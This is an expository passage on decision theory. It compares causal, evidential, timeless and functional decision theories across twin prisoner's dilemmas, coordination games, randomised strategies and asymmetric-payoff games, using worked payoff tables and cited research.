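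An evidential decision theorist conditions on her move, meaning that she treats it as evidence and updates her other beliefs accordingly. If Alice cooperates, she reasons backwards along the causal arrows from her move to her decision rule and the source code it came from, then forwards to Bob's decision rule, Bob's move and her payoff.

A causal decision theorist treats her move as if it were set from outside, which removes the arrow from her decision rule to her move. She therefore can't infer anything about her rule, or about Bob, from her move.

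A functional decision theorist sets the decision rule by changing what the source code turns into wherever anyone compiles it, so setting Alice's rule also changes Bob's. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph that represents this a logical-causal model. An agent who chose a whole decision rule but considered only physical causation would still defect, because changing what the code turns into inside Alice's machine doesn't affect Bob's.

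| Theory | What Alice does in the graph | Kind of graph | Choice against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Conditions on her move | Any that captures the correlation | Cooperate |
| Causal | Sets her move | Physical | Defect |
| Updateless causal | Sets her decision rule | Physical | Defect |
| Updateful functional | Sets her move | Logical | Cooperate |
| Functional | Sets her decision rule | Logical | Cooperate |

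Unlike an "updateless" agent, an "updateful" one takes her observations into account when she calculates expected payoffs. TDT seems closest to updateful functional decision theory, since its followers choose a single action and reason from what they know. In the graph for that theory, MacDermott and colleagues reverse the arrow between Alice's decision rule and her move, so that choosing a move logically affects the rule. They also note that updatelessness makes no difference in the twin version of any normal-form game, where each player makes one choice without observing anything first. This supports the view that TDT and functional decision theory agree in the symmetric games considered so far.

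Evidential and timeless decision theory give different answers when an action is evidence of something that does not depend on the agent's computation. Yudkowsky replaces the smoking lesion with a gene that makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum offers some protection against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. A standard evidential decision theorist avoids gum for the same reason she avoids smoking in the lesion case. A follower of TDT supposes that her computation returns "chew" and checks what changes. Her throat is better protected, but her probability of having the gene is the same because no arrow runs from her computation to her genes, so she chews. In the twin dilemma, however, an arrow does run from her computation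 to Bob's move.

Surgery also works for an action the agent is certain she won't take, because she sets the node herself, however unlikely she thinks the result. The evidential theory instead uses conditional probabilities. The probability that Bob cooperates given that Alice does is the probability that both cooperate divided by the probability that Alice does. If Alice is already certain that she will defect, she would have to divide by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that the evidential theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem unless the agent is certain in advance that she will take both.

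### The argument from impossible worlds

Most of Yudkowsky's case against CDT concerns the situations its followers imagine. In his example, a predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent, which amounts to having a copy of her in another room. His argument applies equally to Alice and Bob.

Before she decides to defect, Alice works out what would happen if she cooperated and Bob defected. But she knows she and Bob are running the same computation on the same inputs, so she is imagining that one computation returns two different answers, as if 678 times 987 were 669,186 in one room and 669,168 in the other. Yudkowsky calls this a "visibly inconsistent world" because Alice can see the contradiction while imagining it.

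Yudkowsky lets an agent imagine impossible things, but says she should never base a decision on a world that she can already see is inconsistent. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could sensibly ask what would follow if it were false, even though it could not have been false. Once they had the proof, they could derive a contradiction from that supposition, and anything follows from a contradiction.

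Yudkowsky therefore has to admit that all but one of the options a follower of TDT considers are impossible too, since a deterministic computation has only one possible output. He says the difference is in what the two agents know. A causal decision theorist knows from the outset that a mismatch with her copy is impossible, but a follower of TDT doesn't know which worlds are impossible as long as she admits even a tiny chance that more thought would change her answer.

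The contrast is real, but it depends on how we read the causal decision theorist's supposition. Yudkowsky's rule concerns faithful, reliable runs of a computation. On the account of counterfactuals that Schwarz considered, a small miracle makes Alice's brain briefly fail to carry out the computation, while Bob's works normally. This breaks the laws of nature, but it doesn't require one computation to have two answers, so a causal decision theorist can reply that she is not imagining a contradiction. She would still have to explain why Alice should base her choice on a malfunction that Alice is sure will not happen.

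Yudkowsky's causal opponent replies by imagining that some force unknown to the predictor presses the button for the agent. If such a force made Alice cooperate while Bob defected, Alice would get nothing, as CDT predicts. On this view, asking what would happen if Alice acted differently means asking what would happen if only her hand moved differently.

Yudkowsky also objects that a causal decision theorist treats herself as a special case. When she watches other people play, she uses their choices to infer what their copies or predictors did, but when she plays, she uses a diagram that leaves out that connection.

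His other complaint is about prediction. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has filled the opaque box 63 times out of 100, and a causal decision theorist relies on that figure. She would like to take both boxes and also bet $100 for a return of $500 if the opaque box is full. She expects to get back $315, but she will almost certainly lose the bet, because the predictor has almost certainly foreseen that she would take both boxes. To avoid the bet, she needs to predict her own choice before making it. She would do so if she followed Joyce's advice to use all free information before acting, so the example is a stronger objection to a careless causal decision theorist than to a careful one.

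A follower of TDT doesn't have to revise her predictions in this way. If she predicts that defecting would get her $1,000 and tries it once out of curiosity, she will get $1,000. A causal decision theorist who is sure that Bob will defect calculates that cooperating would get her nothing, but if she tried it, she would receive $1,000,000. Yudkowsky concedes that experience cannot settle the dispute, because each theory gives the right prediction for the action its followers take. The theories differ only about what would have happened if their followers had acted otherwise, and it is harder to say what makes claims of that kind true.

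### Randomising

So far the shared computation has returned a single action. It could instead return a probability q of playing action 1, and each player would then use a random device to pick the action. The copies will choose the same q, but whether they take the same action depends on their devices.

Suppose the devices are independent, like two fair coins in separate rooms. Both players play action 1 with probability q², and both play action 2 with probability (1 − q)². Alice plays 1 while Bob plays 2 with probability q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely. Her expected payoff is

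V(q) = aq² + (b + c)q(1 − q) + d(1 − q)²

A follower of TDT chooses the q that maximizes V(q). The mismatch payoffs now matter, because mismatches can happen. Alice's computation sets both her own probability and Bob's, whereas a causal decision theorist would hold Bob's fixed while varying her own.

In the twin dilemma, V(q) simplifies to $1,000 + $999,000q. This rises with q, so Alice still cooperates for certain. In general, some mixture beats both single actions if and only if the average of b and c is greater than the larger of a and d. That average is only $500,500 in the twin dilemma. If we raise the reward for defecting against a cooperator to $3,000,000, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the average becomes $1,500,000. Copies with independent devices should then cooperate with a probability of about 0.75, and each can expect about $1,125,000, compared with $1,000,000 from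 mutual cooperation. TDT therefore does not recommend certain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

The devices may not be independent, however. Computers usually generate random numbers with a deterministic algorithm that starts from a value called a seed. Yudkowsky discusses such generators in the context of clinical trials, where they are a good way to assign patients to treatments unless an earlier trial on the same patients used the same generator and seed. Two copies of a program that includes its seed have the same problem. Their "coins" always agree, so they can reach only a or d, and their expected payoff is qa + (1 − q)d. This is an average of a and d, so it can't exceed the larger of them, and randomising doesn't help.

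| Game | V(q) with independent coins | Best q | Expected payoff | Best payoff if the coins always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin dilemma | $1,000 + $999,000q | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hi-Lo | 1 − 2q + 3q² | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Schwarz's game | 1 + 2q − 3q² | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Richter's button, in euros | −1,000 + 2,200q − 1,190q² | 0.924 | 16.8 | 10 |

With independent coins, the best mixtures in Schwarz's and Richter's games are the ones Harper and Skyrms reached using causal decision theory. In Schwarz's game, the causal theorists stop at 1/3 because Alice is indifferent there, while a follower of TDT chooses 1/3 because it maximizes V(q). If the coins always agree, the causal calculation still ends at 1/3, but a follower of TDT who knows how the coins work plays action 2 for certain.

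Players with independent coins fit the definition of identical copies only loosely. MacDermott and colleagues suggest modelling a random choice as an agent observing a source of randomness and then deciding. If Alice and Bob see different results, their inputs differ when they decide, and the computation they share is the earlier one that chose how to respond to each result. The simplest assumption is that this computation returns q and that the device acts on it without letting the player reconsider.

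The advice to play safe in the game with a third action therefore holds only if the copies cannot make their actions differ. If they have independent coins, mixing actions 1 and 2 gives each copy an expected payoff of 4/3, which is already more than the 1.2 from playing safe for certain.

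## In which games with one shared payoff table do the theories agree?

With two actions and one shared payoff table, there are few enough games to go through them all. First suppose that the copies cannot act differently, either because each must pick a single action or because their coins always agree. If Alice follows TDT, she compares a with d. If she follows CDT, she compares a with c for the case where Bob plays action 1, and b with d for the case where he plays action 2. These three comparisons are enough to sort the games, provided none is a tie.

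### Twelve games in four classes

It doesn't matter which action we call action 1. Swapping the names exchanges a with d and b with c but leaves the game itself unchanged. We can therefore always give the name "action 1" to the action that pays more when both players take it. From here on a is greater than d, and action 1 is what TDT recommends to copies who must match. (In Schwarz's game this means swapping the labels, so that a = 1, b = c = 2 and d = 0.)

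Four different payoffs can come in 24 orders, and a is greater than d in half of them. That leaves 12 games.

| Class | Conditions, given a > d | Number of orders | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 is dominant | a > c and b > d | 5 | Twin dilemma with a fine for defecting |
| Action 2 is dominant | c > a and d > b | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Better to match | a > c and d > b | 3 | Hi-Lo, Stag Hunt |
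| Better to differ | c > a and b > d | 3 | Chicken, Schwarz's game, Richter's button |

For copies who must choose the same action, TDT gives the same answers as Hofstadter's superrationality. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, describes superrationality as picking the best outcome on the diagonal of the table, where the players' actions match. Fourny excludes ties and randomising, and uses payoffs only to rank outcomes. A follower of TDT needs only a ranking to choose between single actions. A causal decision theorist also needs the sizes of the payoffs whenever neither action is dominant, because she has to weight them by p, her credence that Bob plays action 1.

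### Games with a dominant action

When one action is dominant, the two theories disagree if and only if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they disagree. TDT recommends action 1 because a > d, so action 2 must be dominant, which means that c > a and d > b. Together, these inequalities give c > a > d > b, the prisoner's dilemma. Conversely, in any game with that order, action 2 is dominant and TDT recommends action 1, for the same reasons as before, so the theories disagree.

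The theories agree in the twin dilemma if defecting carries a $2,000 fine. Defecting then pays $999,000 against a cooperator and loses $1,000 against a defector, while cooperating still pays $1,000,000 and $0 respectively. Cooperating is better by $1,000 whatever Bob does, so a causal decision theorist cooperates. A follower of TDT compares the $1,000,000 from mutual cooperation with the $1,000 loss from mutual defection and also cooperates, as she did without the fine.

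A follower of TDT whose actions must match her copy's therefore rejects a dominant action only when both players would do better if neither took it.

### Stag Hunt

In Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Alice hunts stag | 4; 4 | 0; 3 |
| Alice hunts hare | 3; 0 | 3; 3 |

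Here a = 4, b = 0 and c = d = 3. (The tie between c and d doesn't matter, because neither theory requires comparing them to choose between single actions.) TDT recommends hunting stag, since 4 is more than 3.

For a causal decision theorist, hunting stag is worth 4p and hunting hare is worth 3, so she hunts stag only if p is above 3/4. As in Hi-Lo, her deliberation strengthens whichever leaning she starts with. If p starts at 1/2, hunting stag is worth 2, so she and Bob both end up hunting hare and get 3 each. If p starts at 0.8, hunting stag is worth 3.2, so they both end up hunting stag.

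The theories therefore agree or disagree depending on a starting credence that CDT does not supply. In any game where it is better to match, a causal decision theorist plays action 1 when

p > (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)]

The numerator is what she loses by playing action 1 if Bob plays 2, and a − c is what she loses by playing action 2 if Bob plays 1. The threshold is 1/3 in Hi-Lo. It is 3/4 in Stag Hunt because she loses 3 by hunting stag alone but only 1 by missing a shared stag.

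Against a stranger, the risk of hunting stag alone would be an ordinary reason for caution, but Alice knows that this will not happen if Bob is an exact copy. A causal decision theorist who starts out expecting Bob to hunt hare still gives weight to the possibility of hunting stag alone, and nothing that happens afterwards will show her that she was wrong about Bob.

Letting the copies flip independent coins doesn't change TDT's advice here. A mixture beats both single actions only if the average of b and c is greater than a, but when matching is better, b and c are both below a.

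### Chicken

Chicken is a standard example of a game in which the players do better by choosing different actions. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can give way (action 1) or go straight (action 2).

| | Bob gives way | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives way | 3; 3 | 1; 5 |
| Alice goes straight | 5; 1 | 0; 0 |

TDT recommends giving way, for a payoff of 3 instead of 0. To a causal decision theorist, giving way is worth 1 + 2p and going straight is worth 5p, where p is the probability that the copy gives way. Neither action is ratifiable, because she would rather go straight and get 5 if she is sure that both will give way, and would rather give way and get 1 if she is sure that both will go straight. An agent who deliberates as Skyrms described stops at p = 1/3, where both actions are worth 5/3.

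If each copy gives way with probability 1/3 using an independent coin, each has an expected payoff of 5/3. If their coins always agree, they both give way a third of the time and crash the rest of the time, so the expected payoff is only 1.

A follower of TDT gives way for certain even if the coins are independent, but this is a borderline case because the average of b and c is 3, the same as a. Suppose the reward for going straight against a driver who gives way rises from 5 to 10. If both copies give way with probability q, the expected payoff is V(q) = 11q − 8q², which peaks at about 3.78 when q = 11/16. In the causal calculation, where p is the probability that the other driver gives way, the two actions have equal expected payoffs when 1 + 2p = 10p. This gives p = 1/8 and an expected payoff of 1.25.

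| | c = 5 | c = 10, independent coins |
|---|---|---|
| TDT: probability of giving way | 1 | 11/16 |
| TDT: expected payoff | 3 | 3.78 |
| Deliberational CDT: probability of giving way | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| Deliberational CDT: expected payoff | 5/3 | 1.25 |

The larger reward leaves the causal copies worse off. It makes going straight more attractive, so the balance point shifts to a lower chance that Bob gives way, and the chance of a crash rises from 4/9 to 49/64. Copies who follow TDT crash with probability about 0.1, and they gain from the larger reward because each is equally likely to collect it.

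### What each theory counts

The gap between the two theories has a simple form when the coins are independent. Suppose both copies play action 1 with probability q. A causal decision theorist asks how much better action 1 is for her than action 2 while Bob's probability stays where it is:

G(q) = q(a − c) + (1 − q)(b − d)

A follower of TDT asks how V(q) changes when q rises for both copies together. Since V(q) = aq² + (b + c)q(1 − q) + d(1 − q)², its slope is

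V′(q) = 2aq + (b + c)(1 − 2q) − 2d(1 − q)

We can rearrange this into two parts:

V′(q) = [q(a − c) + (1 − q)(b − d)] + [q(a − b) + (1 − q)(c − d)]

The first bracket is G(q), the effect on Alice's payoff of changing her own action. The second is the effect on her payoff of Bob changing his. When Bob moves from action 2 to action 1, Alice's payoff goes from b to a if she plays action 1, and from d to c if she plays action 2.

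In the twin dilemma, Alice loses $1,000 if she switches from defecting to cooperating, and gains $1,000,000 if Bob makes the same switch. A causal decision theorist counts only the loss, while a follower of TDT counts both the loss and the gain and gets a slope of $999,000.

Roemer (2018) draws a similar contrast between two kinds of player. A "Nash player" asks which strategy is best for her given what the others are playing, while a "Kantian player" asks which single strategy she would most like everyone to play. Roemer's Kantian cooperates because it is the best way to reach her own goal, and Roemer denies that this is altruism. Roemer is describing people who recognise that they are "all in the same boat", whereas identical copies will choose the same q however they reason.

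If we subtract the first bracket from the second, every term containing q cancels and only c − b is left. The slope can therefore also be written as

V′(q) = 2G(q) + (c − b)

When a follower of TDT chooses a mixture, the slope is zero, so G(q) = (b − c)/2. In Chicken with c = 10, this is −4.5. At q = 11/16, a causal decision theorist expects 2.375 from giving way and 6.875 from going straight, so she would gain 4.5 by going straight.

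### When both players always get the same payoff

The extra term disappears if b = c. In a symmetric game, Bob gets c whenever Alice gets b, so b = c means that they receive equal amounts in every outcome. They then want the same outcome even if both are selfish. Hi-Lo, Schwarz's game and Richter's button all have b = c. A prisoner's dilemma never has b = c, because c must be its highest payoff and b its lowest.

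When b = c, the slope of V(q) is exactly twice CDT's gain, G(q). We say that CDT permits q if playing action 1 with probability q is ratifiable. This requires G(q) = 0 if q is strictly between 0 and 1, G(1) ≥ 0 if q = 1, and G(0) ≤ 0 if q = 0.

For copies with independent coins, TDT recommends the q that maximizes V(q). If that q lies between 0 and 1, the slope of V(q) is zero there, so G(q) is zero too. If it is 1, V(q) cannot be falling as q reaches 1, so G(1) is not negative. If it is 0, V(q) cannot be rising from there, so G(0) is not positive. In every case, CDT permits what TDT recommends. This is why the best mixtures in Schwarz's and Richter's games are the ones that Harper and Skyrms had reached by causal reasoning.

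The reverse does not hold. In Hi-Lo, CDT permits q = 1/3 as well as q = 1 and q = 0, even though q = 1/3 has an expected payoff of 2/3, the lowest on the curve. The slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, so a causal decision theorist at q = 1/3 sees no gain from changing its own q while its copy's stays fixed.

In the games where it is better to differ, the theories also agree only when b = c. CDT permits only one q in these games, the mixture at which both actions are equally good. If TDT recommends a mixture, G(q) at that mixture is (b − c)/2, which is zero only when b = c. If TDT recommends action 1 for certain, a causal decision theorist would switch to action 2, because c > a. In Stag Hunt, b and c differ, but CDT still permits what TDT recommends.

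### Teams and forgetful players

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general version of the b = c result for teams in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. It covers games with any number of players and actions in which everyone receives the same payoff. If players in symmetrical positions share a strategy, and no small change made by all of them together would raise the payoff, then no player can gain by changing alone, however large the change.

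The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the shared strategy is optimal, but one player could gain by switching to some action. If every player in the same position shifts a small probability towards that action, the chance that exactly one player's action changes is roughly proportional to the shift, while the chance that two or more change shrinks much faster as the shift gets smaller. For a small enough shift, the gain from a single change outweighs any loss from multiple changes, so the original strategy was not optimal.

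One example from Emmons and colleagues has two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they go to the same place. If the taxis must share a strategy, they do best by each tossing a fair coin, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5, and neither can improve on this alone. In another version, each group is so large that it needs both taxis, and the payoff is 1 if the taxis match and 0 if they don't. Tossing fair coins is again an equilibrium, but it is now the worst shared strategy, with an expected payoff of 0.5. Emmons and colleagues also tested their ideas on computer-generated games, and left out the prisoner's dilemma because it would lose its essential structure if both players had to receive the same payoff.

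An older application, McLennan's (1998) *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, concerns elections in which voters have the same preferences but different information. Simple properties of common-interest games imply that theorems about how well naive voters choose as a group have counterparts for sophisticated voters.

Other researchers have reached the same result by studying a single forgetful player. Someone who has to make the same decision twice, and can't remember whether she has already made it, is in much the same position as two copies whose payoffs coincide. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that such a player is in a causal equilibrium if, whenever she has to act, she would not gain by departing from her strategy just that once. According to *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025),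 Lambert, Marple and Shoham showed in 2019 that these equilibria correspond to Nash equilibria of a related game with several players, in which nobody forgets anything and certain players use the same strategy.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a general form of the slope comparison. If the player makes an action slightly more likely every time she faces a decision, her expected payoff changes at a rate equal to the action's causal value multiplied by the number of times she expects to face that decision. For two copies that number is 2, which explains the factor of 2 in 2G(q).

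They also repeat an earlier result that the best strategy to adopt in advance is always a causal equilibrium, but not every causal equilibrium is the best strategy. In their main example, one such equilibrium is worth 0, although another strategy is worth 5/4. The player could reach an outcome worth 5 only by departing from the equilibrium twice, and a causal decision theorist considers one departure at a time. The online post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* makes the corresponding claim about updateless decision theory (UDT). SIA is a rule for dividing one's credence among the situations one might be in, and the post describes UDT in these cases as CDT with that rule plus some way of finding the best equilibrium.

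All of this depends on independent coins, as *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) shows with an example. A woman wakes on three days, each time with no memory of the other awakenings, and presses Left or Right. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it all three times. She assumes that her choices on the other two days match each other. If she presses Left on both, pressing Right today raises her payment from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on both, pressing Right today raises it from nothing to $100. A causal decision theorist therefore presses Right every day and gets $100, although pressing Left every day would have paid $200.

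Her three selves share one payoff, yet CDT rules out the best thing that they could all do. If each self had an independent coin, the best plan would be to press Left with a probability of about 0.854, which is worth about $221, and CDT would permit it. (It would also permit always pressing Right.)

### A prisoner's dilemma in which TDT randomises

Raising the reward for defecting against a cooperator can move TDT away from certain cooperation, as it did in the twin dilemma when the reward rose to $3,000,000. For an example with smaller numbers, take a = 3, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 1. Cooperating always looks worse to a causal decision theorist, since G(q) = −1 − 4q, so she defects and gets 1. For copies with independent coins, the slope is

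V′(q) = 2(−1 − 4q) + 8 = 6 − 8q

This is zero at q = 3/4. The probability that both players cooperate is then 9/16, and the probability that both defect is 1/16. Each has a 3/16 chance of defecting against a cooperator and the same chance of cooperating against a defector. The expected payoff is 3.25, compared with 3 for certain cooperation. Alice accepts the risk of getting 0 because she has an equal chance of getting 8.

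With the other payoffs unchanged, certain cooperation remains best as long as c is no more than 6. Above that, the best probability of cooperating is

q = 1/2 + (a − d) / [2(b + c − a − d)]

The probability of cooperating that TDT recommends falls towards 1/2 as c rises but never reaches it. At c = 104, it is 0.51. Because a > d, TDT never recommends certain defection in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, so it still disagrees with CDT whatever kind of coins the players have.

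With independent coins, the theories can also disagree in games that have a dominant action but are not prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose a = 2, b = 10, c = 0 and d = 1. Action 1 is dominant, and both players get more if they both take action 1 than if they both take action 2. Copies who must match play action 1 under either theory and get 2 each. With independent coins, a causal decision theorist still plays action 1, but a follower of TDT plays it with probability 4/7 and has an expected payoff of about 3.29. She sometimes takes action 2, even though it is worse for her whatever Bob does, because the same rule makes Bob sometimes take it, and she gets 10 when he takes action 2 and she takes action 1.

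The table below gives the results for all four classes, keeping the convention that a > d. "Mixture" means playing each action with a probability between 0 and 1.

| Class | CDT | TDT, copies must match | TDT, independent coins | When they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 dominant | Action 1 | Action 1 | Action 1, or a mixture if b + c > 2a | Always if copies must match; otherwise unless b + c > 2a |
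| Prisoner's dilemma | Action 2 | Action 1 | Action 1, or a mixture if b + c > 2a | Never |
| Better to match | Action 1 if p is above the threshold, action 2 if below | Action 1 | Action 1 | When p is above the threshold |
| Better to differ | No ratifiable single action; deliberation stops at a mixture | Action 1 | Action 1, or a mixture if b + c > 2a | Only with independent coins and b = c |

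## What do the theories recommend when the two copies have different payoffs?

If Alice and Bob have different payoffs, and each knows which player it is, their inputs differ slightly. This makes little difference if Alice follows causal decision theory, because she needs only her own payoffs and a credence about Bob's move. TDT is harder for her to apply, because she has to work out what Bob's computation would return if hers returned something else, and the description of the game no longer guarantees that the two outputs match.

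### Payoffs on different scales

Sometimes a difference in payoffs doesn't change what the theories recommend. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If we multiply Alice's payoffs by ten and leave Bob's alone, the recommendations stay the same.

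| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 20; 2 | 0; 3 |
| Alice defects | 30; 0 | 10; 1 |

Alice gains 10 by defecting and Bob gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Under CDT they both defect, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 1.

A follower of TDT who assumes that the other copy will act as she does compares only the outcomes in which both make the same choice. As Alice she prefers 20 to 10, and as Bob she prefers 2 to 1, so both copies cooperate and the assumption turns out to be true. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the copies must receive equal amounts in the original game. Here the amounts are unequal, but the argument for cooperating still works because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

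The assumption that the copies' moves will match isn't justified just because it comes true. If each copy instead assumed that the other's move was fixed, both would defect, and nothing that happened would contradict that assumption either. The better reason to expect matching moves is that multiplying someone's utilities by ten changes none of their preferences, even between gambles. If the copies choose by comparing expected payoffs, the factor of ten cancels out of every comparison Alice makes. Her comparisons therefore have the same results as the other copy's, just as two people comparing the same routes would agree on which is shorter if one measured in miles and the other in kilometres.

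Larger differences can upset this even when both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the copies have independent coins, and Alice has the payoffs from the dilemma in which TDT randomises: 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 8 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Bob has the same payoffs, except that he gets only 5 for defecting alone. If each assumes that both will cooperate with the same probability, 3/4 is again best for Alice, but certain cooperation is best for Bob. If they act on this, Alice can expect 4.25 and Bob 2.25, and their probabilities of cooperating differ, although each assumed they would be equal. A difference of scale alone can't cause this, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by ten doesn't change which probability is best.

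### A skewed dilemma

In the next game, mutual cooperation produces the largest total, but Bob gets nearly all of it.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2; 18 | 0; 12 |
| Alice defects | 12; 0 | 4; 4 |

Defection is dominant for Alice, who gets 12 instead of 2 if Bob cooperates and 4 instead of 0 if he defects. Bob has no dominant action, because he does better by cooperating if Alice cooperates (18 instead of 12) and by defecting if she defects (4 instead of 0). If p is his credence that Alice cooperates, his expected payoff is 18p from cooperating and 4 + 8p from defecting, so he should cooperate only if p is above 2/5.

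If both players use CDT, Bob can tell from Alice's payoffs that defecting is her dominant action. He knows that she is a causal decision theorist, so he is certain that she will defect, and he defects too. They get 4 each, at the game's only Nash equilibrium.

What TDT recommends depends on whether the copies know their seats when they choose.

### When the copies do not know their seats

Suppose the sheets of instructions in the two rooms are identical. They give the whole payoff table but don't say who is Alice and who is Bob, and each copy thinks it is equally likely to be either. Each can then average Alice's and Bob's payoffs.

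| Own action | Other copy's action | Payoff if Alice | Payoff if Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Defect | Defect | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average payoffs form an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with a = 10, b = 0, c = 12 and d = 4. The copies also have identical inputs again, so the results for symmetric games apply. A follower of TDT compares 10 with 4 and cooperates. Randomizing with independent coins wouldn't do better, because the average of b and c is only 6. A causal decision theorist finds that cooperating is worth 10p and defecting is worth 4 + 8p, so defecting is better by 4 − 2p, which is at least 2. She defects even though she might be Bob, who would prefer to cooperate with a cooperator, because she goes by the average payoffs, where that preference doesn't appear.

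After two followers of TDT cooperate, one of them learns that she was Alice and has only 2. She would have had 4 if both had defected. But cooperating was a good bet before she knew which copy she was, and the copy who got 18 made the same bet.

The solution relies on ignorance to make the copies' situations identical. Armstrong reports a similar limit in his work on anthropic decision theory, which deals with agents who are unsure which of several agents they are. He describes a principled approach that works for identical agents but fails for non-identical ones. He offers anthropic decision theory as a natural extension to non-identical agents, and claims only that following it brings certain practical gains, not that it is ideal.

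### When each copy knows its seat

Suppose that one sheet reads "you are Alice" and the other "you are Bob". If each copy assumes that their moves will match, each compares only the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Alice would get 2 from mutual cooperation and 4 from mutual defection, so she defects. Bob would get 18 from mutual cooperation and 4 from mutual defection, so he cooperates. The assumption thus leads them to make different moves, and Alice gets 12 while Bob gets nothing.

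Assuming that the moves will differ is no better. Alice then expects 0 from cooperating and 12 from defecting, so she defects. Bob expects the same payoffs and also defects, so their moves match, which contradicts the assumption.

In this game, a follower of TDT can avoid the problem. Alice receives at least 4 if she defects and at most 2 if she cooperates, so she should defect however Bob's move depends on hers. Once Bob sees that Alice will defect whatever he does, he can expect 0 from cooperating and 4 from defecting, so he defects too. Copies who follow TDT, know their seats and choose single actions therefore seem to end up with 4 each, just like copies who follow CDT. The same reasoning applies to the twin dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays Bob only $500. He gets at least $1,000 by defecting and at most $500 by cooperating, so he defects, and Alice has no reason to cooperate with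 him.

That approach doesn't work in other games. Suppose Alice and Bob want to spend the evening together but can't agree in advance where to go. Alice prefers the jazz club and Bob prefers the opera.

| | Bob goes to the jazz club | Bob goes to the opera |
|---|---|---|
| Alice goes to the jazz club | 2; 1 | 0; 0 |
| Alice goes to the opera | 0; 0 | 1; 2 |

If both assume that they will go to the same place, Alice goes to the jazz club and Bob goes to the opera, so they get nothing. Neither player has a choice that is best on every view of how the other's move depends on their own. CDT also needs starting credences to recommend a choice. Alice should go to the jazz club if she gives Bob more than a 1/3 chance of being there, but he should go only if he gives her more than a 2/3 chance. If both credences start at 1/2 and the players act immediately, Alice goes to the jazz club and Bob goes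 to the opera.

Yudkowsky acknowledged this limit in 2009, in a list of problems he could not solve. He wrote that TDT works only if the other agent's decision can be treated as a function of a single argument, one's own choice. Sometimes the description of the problem specifies this function. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the description includes what the predictor does for each choice it might foresee. Yudkowsky also gives the example of Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a selfish driver who is good at reading faces finds a traveller dying in the desert, and will take him to town only if he can see that the traveller will pay him $100 on arrival. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the function comes from symmetry instead, because each player can expect the other's move to correspond to their own.

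Without a specification or a symmetry, the reasoning leads to an infinite regress. Alice wants to cooperate only if Bob's cooperation depends on hers. If he is going to cooperate anyway, she would rather defect. But Bob reasons the same way about her, so his choice depends on how her choice depends on his, and so on. Yudkowsky knew of no general way to stop this regress when the players face asymmetrical choices.

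A reader objected that if reasoning from symmetry is allowed, nobody needs TDT to solve the prisoner's dilemma. According to a reply in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, an agent can prove that two computations with the same overall structure have the same output, even if she hasn't resolved the regress inside them. TDT was meant to let her use that proof when she decides, which CDT does not allow. But she has no such proof in the evening out or the skewed dilemma.

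### Which actions count as the same?

An argument from symmetry also requires a way to match Bob's actions to Alice's. In a prisoner's dilemma, the labels "cooperate" and "defect" seem to provide one. Two simple games with pennies show how much can depend on the choice of matching.

In the correlation game, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and each gets 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Exact copies with no random device always win. In the anti-correlation game, each gets 1 only if their choices differ, so the same copies always lose. If each has an independent coin, the best they can do is choose at random, which gives each an expected payoff of 1/2.

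Yet if we swap the names "heads" and "tails" for one of the players, each game turns into the other. Standard game theory therefore treats them as the same game. Each has two Nash equilibria in which the players pick single actions, and a third in which both randomise evenly. The swap doesn't affect a causal decision theorist's calculation either, because she relabels her credences about Bob along with his actions. But a follower of TDT is certain to win one game and has at best an even chance of winning the other.

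A rational agent's prospects can depend on what the options are called, because the names stand in for a physical fact. Suppose each room has a left button that lights a red lamp and a right button that lights a green one, and the players win if their lamps match. The copies press the same button and win. Then an electrician secretly crosses the wires in one room. The copies know nothing new, so they still press the same button, but now their lamps always differ. The copies share a choice of button, and the wiring in each room determines which colour it lights.

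Computer scientists who study networks of identical processors distinguish the two tasks in the penny games for much the same reason. Processors that run the same program can agree without communicating, but they can't break the symmetry between them unless something differs, such as their random numbers.

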